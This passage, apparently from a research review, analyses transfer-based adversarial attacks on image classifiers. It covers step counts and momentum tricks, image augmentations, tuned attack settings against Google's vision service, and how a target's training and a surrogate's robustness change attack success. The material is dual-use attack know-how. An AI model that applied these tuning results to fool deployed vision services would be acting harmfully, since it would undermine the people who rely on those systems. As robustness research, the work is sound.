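Among the other attacks, GIMI-FGSM peaks at five steps and then declines, while VMI-FGSM keeps improving up to 20. A larger step size helps several of the momentum attacks and hurts PI-FGSM. The decay factor sets how much old gradients count, and the best values were 1.0 and 1.2, close to the peak near 1.0 in the 2017 paper. With a factor of 2, the first gradient would count 512 times as much as the tenth, so later gradients would hardly affect the attack.

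The best settings are the ones that work best on these targets, which a real attacker can't test on. The right-hand column is therefore an upper limit on what tuning can achieve.

### No single number of steps is fair

The best number of steps also depends on the goal and the budget. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (2022), which introduced RAP, tested targeted attacks from a ResNet-50 on Inception-v3 with 10 to 400 steps. Adding RAP to Admix lowered the success rate from 1.4% to 0.6% at the customary ten steps but raised it from 5.8% to 17.1% at 400.

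*Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) sets the number of steps by attack type. At a budget of 4/255, it runs attacks without momentum for 200 steps, because stopping early would understate how well they work, and attacks with momentum for ten, because they get worse with more. This seems to contradict the VGG-16 result, where the plain loop did best with very few steps. The smaller budget may explain the difference, since the gradient at the clean image only has to stay accurate over a shorter distance. The two studies may also have set the step size differently.

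Step counts matter in current work too. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) tested targeted attacks on six commercial models that take both images and text. The average success rate was 69.5% after 100 steps, 85.5% after 300, 82.5% after 400 and 84.5% after 500. The 16-point rise from 100 to 300 steps is far larger than chance would produce with 100 image pairs per model, but chance might explain the small drop after 300.

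### Four added tricks

Zhang, Yao and Wang then added tricks of their own to the attacks.

**Momentum initialisation** starts several copies of the image from random points within the budget, runs a few momentum steps on each, and averages the resulting momentum. It then discards those perturbations and restarts from the clean image with the averaged momentum. GIMI-FGSM does this with a single copy. The trick adds about 50% to the running time, and each extra copy needs its own gradients.

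A **scheduled step size** makes the attack take large steps first and smaller ones later. With the exponential schedule, the first step uses 63% of the budget, the second 23%, the third 9% and the fourth 3%, so the last five steps barely change the image.

The **dual example** method keeps a second perturbation that starts from random noise and grows slowly. It computes gradients at this second perturbation and uses them to update the real one. This collects more gradients near the clean image while still letting the later steps contribute. An ensemble version averages the gradients from several such second perturbations.

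SSA, an existing attack, randomly alters the image's frequency components before each gradient computation. Limiting the changes to the highest 20% of frequencies raised its success rate by 1.8 points, and adding scaling, noise and random deletion within that band brought the total gain to 5.4 points.

The table shows the first three tricks with three of the attacks. For the schedule and the dual example, it gives the best of the step-size sequences tried.

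| Attack | Default | Tuned | Schedule, tuned | Momentum initialisation, tuned | One dual example | Several dual examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loop | 36.1 | 51.6 | 52.2 | | 50.6 | 62.9 |
| Momentum | 55.6 | 56.7 | 59.9 | 64.8 | 61.5 | 66.9 |
| VMI-FGSM | 69.5 | 73.8 | 74.1 | 79.3 | 77.9 | 78.8 |

The paper highlights a 4.4-point gain for VMI-FGSM from the logarithmic schedule (69.5% to 73.9%), but that is at default settings. When both versions use their best settings, the gain is 0.3 points. The claim that scheduling "consistently improves" all seven attacks also depends on picking the right schedule for each one. Of the 28 pairings of attack and schedule, seven do worse than constant steps at default settings and 13 do worse after tuning.

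For the plain loop, a single dual example gives 50.6%, a gain of 14.5 points over the default, but the loop reaches 51.6% with better settings and no extra gradients. Several dual examples and momentum initialisation do improve on tuned baselines, raising the momentum attack by 10.2 and 8.1 points respectively, but they need more gradients per image. Momentum initialisation also helped all five attacks tested with ResNet-18, DenseNet-121 and ViT as surrogates. The spectral results vary more with the surrogate. On ResNet-18, limiting SSA to high frequencies gained only 0.6 points, and SSA itself did worse than Admix.

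### How the attack tricks combine

For attacks on several surrogates at once, Zhang, Yao and Wang added three more tricks. One removes conflicts between the surrogates' gradients, another gives each surrogate a differently transformed image, and the third shuffles the order of the surrogates when the attack uses them one at a time. Shuffling raised the success rate from 85.2% to 87.8% with four surrogates. LGV already shuffles its snapshots this way.

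They tested all 15 pairs of six tricks, counting the dual example and the schedule as one, and averaged over five defended models. Every pair beat the better of its two tricks, by margins ranging from 0.3 points for momentum initialisation with shuffling to 6.8 for the spectral transformation with separate transformations per surrogate. They describe the tricks as "orthogonal", but the comparison didn't include an attack without any tricks, so we can't tell whether the gains add up or partly overlap. None of the pairs interferes as SAM and IR did on CIFAR-10, but these tests used a single budget of 16/255, which would also have missed that interference.

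They also combined all the tricks and then removed them one by one. Average success against the five defences fell from 80.5% to 69.4%. Removing the dual example lowered it by 4.2 points and removing momentum initialisation by 3.2, while removing each of the others lowered it by 1.4 or less. Each trick's drop depends on the order of removal, because a trick removed late has fewer others to overlap with.

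The gain is larger in the main comparison, where VMI-FGSM averages 58.9% on the same five defences without the tricks and 80.5% with them. If the tricks add 11 points, as the removal test indicates, some other difference between the two runs produced the remaining 10 or 11.

### Google's vision service

Zhang, Yao and Wang also tested five attacks on Google's vision service, using the VGG-16 surrogate and 100 adversarial examples per attack. At default settings, the average success rate was 23.6%. Tuning a few settings raised it by 11.6 points to 35.2%, and adding all the new tricks raised it by a similar 10.8 points to 46.0%.

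The settings vary widely between attacks:

| Attack | Steps | Momentum decay | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loop | 2 | | |
| MI-FGSM | 5 | 1.2 | |
| PI-FGSM | 18 | 0.95 | Step size 0.8 times the usual |
| VMI-FGSM | 32 | 1.0 | 15 nearby images instead of 20 |
| GIMI-FGSM | 4 | 1.3 | 9 trial steps instead of 5 |

Some of the improvement comes from extra computation. The default VMI-FGSM computes about 210 gradients per image, and the tuned version computes about 512. Tuning the plain loop reduces its gradients from ten to two.

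With 100 images, the success rate of one attack has a sampling error of 4 to 5 points, so the averages are only approximate. According to the paper, the researchers made the adjustment to boost performance against Google's service. If they chose the settings by querying it, the 11.6 points are more than an attacker without access would get. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao and colleagues avoided this problem by not tuning on the services, which would have cost too much. They warn that their ranking of attack algorithms holds only for the settings they chose.

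### Forty-six image augmentations

Input diversity is one way to alter the image during an attack. In *The Ultimate Combo*, Yun, Weingarten and colleagues (2024) tested 46 others, including colour changes, blurring, rotation, artificial fog and erased patches. Most of these come from image classifier training, but here the attack applies them before each gradient computation and leaves the surrogate's weights unchanged.

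They attacked 12 ImageNet networks, four of them adversarially trained, and six CIFAR-10 networks. They used a ten-step momentum attack, with a main ImageNet budget of 16/255. No augmentation was competitive alone, so they added each one to DST, an existing mix of input diversity, pixel scaling and translation. From an Inception-v3 surrogate, DST had an average success rate of 81.8%. Adding greyscale copies of the image raised this to 87.0%, a larger gain than any of the more elaborate augmentations gave. Adding CutMix lowered it to 54.0%.

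An attack can combine augmentations in series, applying them one after another to the same image, or in parallel, applying each one to its own copy and averaging the gradients. With greyscale, erasing and sharpening, a serial attack would use one image that is grey, partly erased and sharpened, while a parallel attack would use three images with one change each. For one large set of augmentations, parallel composition averaged 88.9% and serial composition 26.1%. The surrogate still classified 82.4% of the augmented images correctly in the parallel version but only 21.0% in the serial one, so its gradients on the serial images probably had little to do with the original object. This fits the back-end search in TA-Bench, where adding more transformations to one image eventually weakened the attack.

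To test whether more augmentations are better, Yun and colleagues tried all 128 combinations of DST and six augmentations, one from each of six categories. Adding an augmentation nearly always raised the success rate or left it unchanged. Only sharpening and style transfer, which repaints the image in the manner of a Picasso portrait, sometimes lowered it. The best combination used everything except style transfer. A genetic search over 48 techniques then found a combination of 33.

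The table compares these with earlier attacks. The first two success columns average over all surrogates, and the Google column uses four surrogates together.

| Attack | Gradients per step | Seconds per image | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets | Google's service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DST | 5 | 0.72 | 82.1 | 77.4 | 73.4 |
| DST with greyscale | 10 | 1.10 | 86.2 | 83.1 | |
| VMI-FGSM with DST | 105 | 11.29 | 82.9 | 82.5 | 72.6 |
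| TA-Bench's mix (100 steps) | 1 | 1.65 | 85.0 | 65.4 | 81.3 |
| Best of 128 combinations | 30 | 3.62 | 89.6 | 85.3 | 76.5 |
| 33 augmentations | 165 | 40.27 | 92.6 | 91.8 | 82.1 |

More augmentation usually helps, but not against every target. The largest combination scores highest in every column, but it takes 24 times as long as TA-Bench's mix and beats it by only 0.8 points on Google's service. At a perturbation limit of 8/255, with Inception-v3 as surrogate, TA-Bench's mix does better than the largest combination on five of the seven ordinary targets, though much worse on the vision transformer and the adversarially trained networks. Against NRP, a defence that cleans the image before classification, the 33 augmentations reach 55.8%, the smaller combination 65.3% and VMI-FGSM with DST 80.0%.

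Adding augmentations in parallel also means computing more gradients, so part of the benefit could come from the extra computation, but two checks suggest that this isn't the main reason. Using only 30 of the 165 images at each step gave roughly the same success in a seventh of the time, and giving the older attacks more images barely improved them. The genetic search could also have overfitted, because it scored combinations on the same ImageNet targets as the final results. It found its combination in two generations of 20 candidates, which limits the overfitting, and the combination also did best on CIFAR-10 against an ensemble built to resist transfer (80.0% at a budget of 0.04, compared with at most 52.6% for the four earlier attacks).

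### Smoothing during the attack instead of during training

Yun and colleagues explain their results by smoothness, the same property that JR and adversarial training give a surrogate. Their theorem covers an attack that averages the gradient over copies with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. Let K be the steepest slope of the surrogate's loss and z standard Gaussian noise. Then

$$\hat g(x) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\nabla_x \ell(f(x+\sigma z), y)\big], \qquad \lVert \hat g(x) - \hat g(x') \rVert_2 \le \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac{K}{\sigma}\,\lVert x - x' \rVert_2$$

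Doubling the noise halves the limit on how fast the averaged gradient can change between two images. The paper prints σ² in the denominator, but its integral gives σ. Most of the 46 augmentations aren't additive noise, so the theorem doesn't cover them. Yun and colleagues therefore measured how similar the gradients were between consecutive steps, and attacks with more consistent gradients usually transferred better. Gaussian noise with DST had the most consistent gradients but transferred slightly worse than the best of the 128 combinations, so smoothness isn't the only factor.

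If augmentation and training tricks both work partly by smoothing the gradient, their gains should overlap. The gains from input diversity and JR did overlap in small-budget attacks on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet the overlap was far from complete, since input diversity still greatly improved transfer from a SAM surrogate. Neither attack-side study included a retrained surrogate.

### What a gain from training has to exceed

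The size of these effects depends on the attack, so the same gain from retraining can be strong evidence in one test and weak in another. Under the plain loop at ten steps and 16/255, choosing a better number of steps could match an improvement of up to 15 points over an ordinary surrogate. With momentum, tuning adds only about a point. The 2026 benchmark used momentum for its retrained surrogates, so a badly chosen step count probably explains little of their lead. But momentum initialisation or several dual examples add 8 to 10 points to a tuned momentum attack from VGG-16. In the benchmark, QAA and MTA gained 8.5 and 8.7 points over an ordinary ResNet-50, so an attacker might do as well by keeping the downloaded network and improving the attack, though the comparison is rough because the surrogates and targets differ. DRA's gain of 48 points is much larger than what these attack changes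 add.

A retrained surrogate can also have its own best step count, so tuning only the baseline would be unfair to it. In the LGV study, Gubri and colleagues checked both surrogates on validation data. The ordinary network reached its best success rate at around 50 steps for every target. LGV also peaked at around 50 steps against the ResNet-type targets, but its success rate against two Inception networks was already falling by then. They used 50 steps for both surrogates, which favours the ordinary network, so a poorly tuned baseline does not explain LGV's lead in that study.

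## How the target's own training changes the result

Most of the comparisons so far change what the attacker does and keep the targets fixed, but the success rate depends on both the surrogate and the target. In Zhang and colleagues' matched-recipe tests on CIFAR-10, copying an adversarially trained target's recipe could beat SAM with JR. Three later studies vary the target more widely. One changes ordinary settings such as the learning rate, and the other two change whether the target is trained to resist attacks.

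### The target's learning rate

In *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, Zimmer and Karame (2025) trained ResNet-18 targets on CIFAR-10, changing one setting at a time from a common default of learning rate 0.1, weight decay 0.0005, momentum 0.9 and batch size 128. They also trained ensembles of three, five or seven networks that average their logits. In some ensembles every network trained on the full data set, while in the ones they call distributed, each network trained on a separate part of it.

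The transfer attack was CWA, which searches for flat regions shared by several surrogates. It used ten surrogates of various architectures, a budget of 8/255 and 1,000 test images. Zimmer and Karame also ran Square Attack, a query attack, with 500 queries per image. Query attacks repeatedly send altered images to the target and use its outputs to improve them.

The table gives the targets' accuracy in per cent. The distributed ensemble has three networks, each trained on a random third of the data.

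| Learning rate | Single network: clean / transfer / query | Distributed ensemble: clean / transfer / query | ImageNet network: clean / transfer / query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 83 / 48 / 13 | 75 / 62 / 20 | |
| 0.001 | 89 / 31 / 20 | 83 / 66 / 32 | 47 / 20 / 12 |
| 0.01 | 93 / 1 / 22 | 90 / 30 / 36 | 65 / 14 / 30 |
| 0.1 | 95 / 0 / 26 | 92 / 7 / 48 | 69 / 11 / 34 |
| 0.4 | 93 / 0 / 26 | 92 / 2 / 44 | 67 / 11 / 31 |

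When the single CIFAR-10 target network was trained at the default learning rate, the transfer attack fooled it on every image. When it was trained at a learning rate of 0.001, the same attack from the same surrogates left it 31% accurate.

The abstract reports that a lower learning rate improves robustness to transfer "by up to 64%". This is a 64-point rise in the distributed ensemble's accuracy under the transfer attack, from 2% at the highest learning rates to 66% at 0.001. The gain from the default rate is 59 points, and clean accuracy falls by nine. A single network gains at most 49 points. Using more networks can help about as much as lowering the learning rate. At the default rate, the distributed ensemble keeps 63% accuracy under the transfer attack with seven networks, compared with 7% with three.

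Zimmer and Karame say that their findings hold on ImageNet. The direction is the same, but the gain is much smaller and the loss of clean accuracy is larger. Lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.001 raises accuracy under the transfer attack by 9 points and reduces clean accuracy by 22 points. This would improve a defender's overall accuracy only if more than about 70% of incoming images were transfer attacks. On CIFAR-10, the same change improves a single network's overall accuracy once about 16% of images are attacks.

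A higher learning rate helps against query attacks. The largest gain is 28 points, again for the distributed ensemble, which rises from 20% at a rate of 0.0001 to 48% at 0.1. A single network improves by at most 16 points.

### Weight decay, momentum and batch size

Larger batches and weaker weight decay also make the target harder to fool with transferred examples. For a single CIFAR-10 network, training with batches of 2,048 images raises accuracy under the transfer attack from 0% to 27% but lowers clean accuracy from 95% to 91%. Reducing the learning rate to 0.002 lowers clean accuracy by the same amount but raises accuracy under attack to only 15%, so larger batches may be the better option.

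The effect of weight decay is less regular. Accuracy under the transfer attack is 16% at a weight decay of 0.000001, 41% at 0.000004 and 18% at 0.000008. Zimmer and Karame averaged each result over three runs, but this rise and fall suggests that the runs still vary a lot.

Lower momentum makes no difference to a single network, which stays at 0% for every value from 0.8 to 0.95, but it raises the distributed ensemble of three from 7% at the default to 24% at 0.8.

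All ten surrogates kept the default settings throughout, so the experiments can't separate two explanations. A low learning rate might make a target hard to attack from any surrogate, or it might only make the target unlike surrogates trained at 0.1. If the second is right, an attacker could regain much of the lost attack success by training some surrogates at a low rate. A grid of surrogate learning rates against target learning rates would test this without a new method. CWA is also not the strongest attack available, since it did worse than a plain average over networks in the 2026 benchmark.

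### The smoothness argument

Zimmer and Karame attribute their results to the target's smoothness. Earlier work found that a lower learning rate leads to sharper minima in weight space, and Zimmer and Karame argue that sharper minima go with higher curvature in pixel space. A highly curved target should resist transfer because its loss surface varies in ways that a smooth surrogate's does not. But it should also be easier to fool with query-based attacks, because a smaller perturbation is enough to change its prediction.

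They support the first half with an upper bound on the probability of transfer, adapted from earlier work by another group:

$$\Pr(\text{transfer}) \;\le\; \frac{\xi_F}{m_F - \epsilon B_F\Big(1+\sqrt{\tfrac{1+S}{2}}\Big) - \sigma_F\epsilon^2} \;+\; \frac{\xi_G}{m_G - \epsilon B_G\Big(1+\sqrt{\tfrac{1+S}{2}}\Big) - \sigma_G\epsilon^2}$$

F is the surrogate and G is the target. For each network, ξ is the average loss on clean data, m is the smallest loss for any wrong label, B is the steepest slope of the loss, and σ is the largest curvature of the loss. S is the highest gradient similarity between the two networks, and ε is the maximum Euclidean length of the perturbation. The bound applies only when both denominators are positive.

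In their formula, the bound on transfer becomes looser when the target becomes less smooth (σ_G rises) and nothing else changes, although they state in their proposition that the bound falls. Suppose m_G is 5, the gradient term is 2 and the curvature term σ_Gε² is 1, so that the target's denominator is 2. Doubling σ_G lowers the denominator to 1, which doubles the target's part of the bound.

A lower gradient similarity S raises both denominators and tightens the bound, as claimed. The measurements support this part of the argument. The median similarity between a surrogate trained at a learning rate of 0.1 and the targets was about 0.25 when the targets were trained at high learning rates, and it approached zero as the target's rate fell. Curvature in pixel space rose at the same time, as expected, but the drop in similarity is enough to explain the resistance to transfer. The low-rate targets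 may therefore resist transfer mainly because they differ from the surrogates.

### Searching for settings that resist both attacks

Since the two attacks call for opposite learning rates, Zimmer and Karame searched all four settings at once for a compromise. They used a genetic algorithm to try 100 combinations, optimizing for clean accuracy and for the score against whichever of the two attacks did more damage. They then picked the most robust combinations that lost no more than five points of clean accuracy relative to a single network.

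The chosen single network's accuracy is 87% on clean images, 51% under the transfer attack and 30% under the query attack. Its learning rate, 0.129, is above the default, so its resistance to transfer must come from the other settings, which include batches of 1,024 images and a weight decay about 1/24 of the default. The best seven-network ensemble trained on full data also uses a high learning rate and large batches. Only one of the four recommended combinations, the one for the five-network distributed ensemble, uses a very low learning rate (0.0017).

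The comparison slightly overstates the benefit against query attacks. The single network's baseline of 28% is an average over all the settings tried earlier, and the chosen network reaches 30%. Accuracy under the query attack with the default settings ranges from 26% to 34% across the four one-at-a-time experiments, so a two-point gain is too small to be meaningful. The gain against transfer attacks is far outside this range. Adversarial training still protects a single network better than tuning, by another 18 points against transfer attacks and 38 against query attacks, but it takes much more computation.

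### Standard and adversarially trained models against each other

Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, asked which kind of surrogate works best against which kind of target. They used four small architectures as surrogates (DenseNet-121, EfficientNet-B0, MobileNetV2 and ViT-Tiny) and eight larger ones as targets. For each architecture, they took a standard model from a public library and adversarially trained another themselves with a budget of 2/255.

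The attack was MIG, which uses momentum and averages the gradient over 20 copies of the image, ranging from almost black to full brightness. The attack ran on 2,000 ImageNet images, two from each class, with a budget of 16/255. The table gives the targets' average accuracy, so lower numbers mean better transfer. The first row is the average of the published clean accuracies.

| Surrogate | Standard targets | Adversarially trained targets |
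|---|---|---|
| No attack | 78.3 | 64.3 |
| Standard | 32.9 | 48.1 |
| Adversarially trained | 26.6 | 13.2 |

Adversarially trained surrogates are better against both kinds of target, but their advantage is larger against adversarially trained targets (34.9 points) than against standard ones (6.3 points).

Standard surrogates do unusually badly against adversarially trained targets. Their attacks remove 16.2 points of accuracy from these targets, compared with 45.4 from standard ones. Attacks from adversarially trained surrogates remove about the same from both, 51.2 points from adversarially trained targets and 51.7 from standard ones. Awad and colleagues emphasise the 13.2%, which they take as a sign that adversarially trained models are especially vulnerable to one another, but the adversarially trained targets are 14 points less accurate before any attack.

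Awad and colleagues found that the standard surrogate beat its adversarially trained version in five of 32 pairings of surrogate architecture and standard target. Three of the five involve closely related architectures. For example, DenseNet-201 kept 8.5% accuracy when attacked with a standard DenseNet-121 and 12.0% when attacked with an adversarially trained one. Against adversarially trained targets, the standard surrogate never beat the adversarially trained one. An attacker who can guess the target's architecture family but expects standard training may therefore do better with a standard pretrained surrogate.

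### A ranking that depends on the mix of targets

Averages over a set of targets depend on how many of them are robust. The next table shows the same study's results, averaged separately for each surrogate.

| Surrogate architecture | Standard surrogate: standard / robust targets | Adversarially trained surrogate: standard / robust targets |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 28.5 / 49.0 | 23.6 / 11.2 |
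| EfficientNet-B0 | 22.8 / 45.1 | 19.7 / 8.4 |
| MobileNetV2 | 40.0 / 49.1 | 28.2 / 11.3 |
| ViT-Tiny | 40.2 / 49.2 | 34.9 / 21.7 |

Take the standard EfficientNet-B0 and the adversarially trained ViT-Tiny. If a share p of the test set's targets is adversarially trained, and each target has the average accuracy for its type, the scores are:

$$A_{\text{EfficientNet}} = 22.8(1-p) + 45.1p, \qquad A_{\text{ViT}} = 34.9(1-p) + 21.7p$$

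When two of the ten targets in a test set are adversarially trained, the ordinary EfficientNet-B0 scores 27.2% and ViT-Tiny scores 32.3%. Lower is better, so EfficientNet-B0 appears to be the better surrogate by 5 points. When five of the ten are adversarially trained, the scores are 33.9% and 28.3%, and ViT-Tiny is better by almost 6 points. The surrogates and the attack are the same in both tests, and the ranking flips when about 34% of the targets are adversarially trained.

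All nine of TA-Bench's main targets have standard training. The 2026 benchmark includes five defences among its 13 models, but only one of the five is adversarially trained.

The same calculation doesn't reverse the ranking of the two training types. Adversarially trained surrogates already lead when no targets are robust, and adding robust targets widens the gap. When 20% of targets are robust, adversarially trained surrogates average 23.9% and standard ones 35.9%. At 50%, the averages are 19.9% and 40.5%.

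### When the attacker should match the defender

A larger study with smaller attack budgets found that the best type of surrogate does reverse. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, collected 98 undefended and 92 defended models for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, of which 181 were usable. The defended models come from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers. They ran nine attacks with the budgets RobustBench uses, 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

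For each data set, the surrogates were the least robust, the median and the most robust defended model. The table shows how many percentage points the attacks added to each target's clean error rate, averaged over the nine attacks.

| Surrogate | CIFAR-10, undefended targets | CIFAR-10, defended targets | ImageNet, undefended targets | ImageNet, defended targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 71.4 | 2.5 | 33.2 | 1.7 |
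| Defended, least robust | 14.7 | 7.2 | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| Defended, median | 20.9 | 9.0 | 8.2 | 4.2 |
| Defended, most robust | 22.2 | 8.3 | 7.8 | 4.4 |

Defended surrogates work better against defended targets, but undefended surrogates work better against undefended targets by a much larger margin. On CIFAR-10, switching from an undefended surrogate to the median defended one gains 6.5 points against a defended target and loses 50.6 points against an undefended one.

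Averaging over a mixed set of targets would almost completely hide the gain from defended surrogates. They would come out ahead only if about 89% of the CIFAR-10 targets, or 91% of the ImageNet targets, were defended. In this study, 66 of the 78 CIFAR-10 targets (85%) are defended, which is still too few. Pooled over all 78, the undefended surrogates add 13.1 points of error and the median defended one adds 10.8. Finding out how to attack defended models therefore requires reporting results on them separately.

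Some attacks gain much more than average from a defended surrogate. VNI-FGSM, which combines variance tuning with look-ahead momentum, raises the error of defended CIFAR-10 targets by 3.4 percentage points with an undefended surrogate and by 17.2 with the median defended one. Fenaux and colleagues compare the 17.2 points with 4.6, the best result from any undefended surrogate, and conclude that earlier benchmarks underestimated transfer attacks on defended models by up to 3.73 times. Even with 17.2 points of added error, the targets classify most images correctly.

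*RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) supports the same pattern for ImageNet at 4/255. Robust surrogates raised success against robust targets by 6.49 points on average. LGV's success rate was 87.39% against an undefended model but 2.17% against an adversarially trained one from 2020.

LGV is an exception to the matching rule in the study by Fenaux and colleagues. It adds 89.5 points of error to undefended CIFAR-10 targets when it starts from the most robust defended surrogate, almost as much as the 92.5 points it adds from undefended surrogates. It adds only 3.8 points to defended targets from that surrogate, while VNI-FGSM adds 15.6. Fenaux and colleagues suspect that LGV's fine-tuning removes the surrogate's robustness. This seems likely, since the fine-tuning undid SAM in the same way.

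They also conclude that a defended surrogate's robustness hardly matters. They divided the CIFAR-10 defended models into ten groups by robustness and used one random model from each as a surrogate. The correlation between the surrogate's robustness and its transfer to other defended models lay between −0.5 and 0.5 for every attack. With only ten surrogates, correlations of that size are compatible with no effect, but they don't rule out a real one, such as the rise and fall in transfer seen with little robustness.

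Fenaux and colleagues then treated the choices as a game. For VNI-FGSM on ImageNet, the attacker's payoffs are these error rates on the target:

| Surrogate | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.2 | 30.0 |
| Defended | 34.8 | 36.4 |

If the attacker knows that the target is defended, the best choice is a defended surrogate, and the error rate is 36.4%. A defender who secretly uses an undefended model 21.5% of the time lowers this to 36.1%, because the attacker can no longer match the target every time. Disclosing the choice therefore raises the error rate by about a third of a point. Across all attacks and both data sets, disclosure makes no difference in seven of 18 cases and raises the error rate by at most 1.04 points in the others. These small increases depend on a rule of the game that makes a transparent defender commit to one type of model. Because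 the game is zero-sum, a defender allowed to mix models could announce the 21.5% without raising the error rate, as long as the attacker didn't know which model would handle each image.

### Why the studies disagree about ordinary targets

Both studies found that robust surrogates work better against robust targets. Against ordinary targets, Awad and colleagues found that adversarially trained surrogates did 6 points better than ordinary ones, while Fenaux and colleagues found that defended surrogates did at least 25 points worse. The attack budget is the most likely reason for this disagreement. Awad and colleagues used only 16/255, the budget at which RFA overtook the ordinary surrogate under TA-Bench's best back-end.

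Their surrogates are also only mildly robust. They were trained with a budget of 2/255, which is an eighth of the attack budget and half the 4/255 at which RobustBench ranks ImageNet models. A surrogate from RobustBench may already be too robust to transfer well to ordinary targets. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021) suggests this could be because very robust networks discard small features that ordinary networks rely on. But Fenaux and colleagues found that their most robust surrogates transferred to ordinary targets at least as well as their least robust ones, so this explanation doesn't fit every result.

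A budget of 16/255 also makes success harder to interpret. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind the 2026 benchmark, argue in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* that untargeted attacks at this size may lower accuracy by distorting the image, without finding a weakness that the two models share. They recommend 4/255 for untargeted tests. The matrix by Awad and colleagues partly checks this concern. At 16/255, perturbations from standard surrogates removed only 16 points from adversarially trained targets, so distortion of that kind can't account for the 51 points that adversarially trained surrogates removed. However, perturbations from adversarially trained surrogates may disturb the object's visible shape more, so distortion could still explain part of their advantage.
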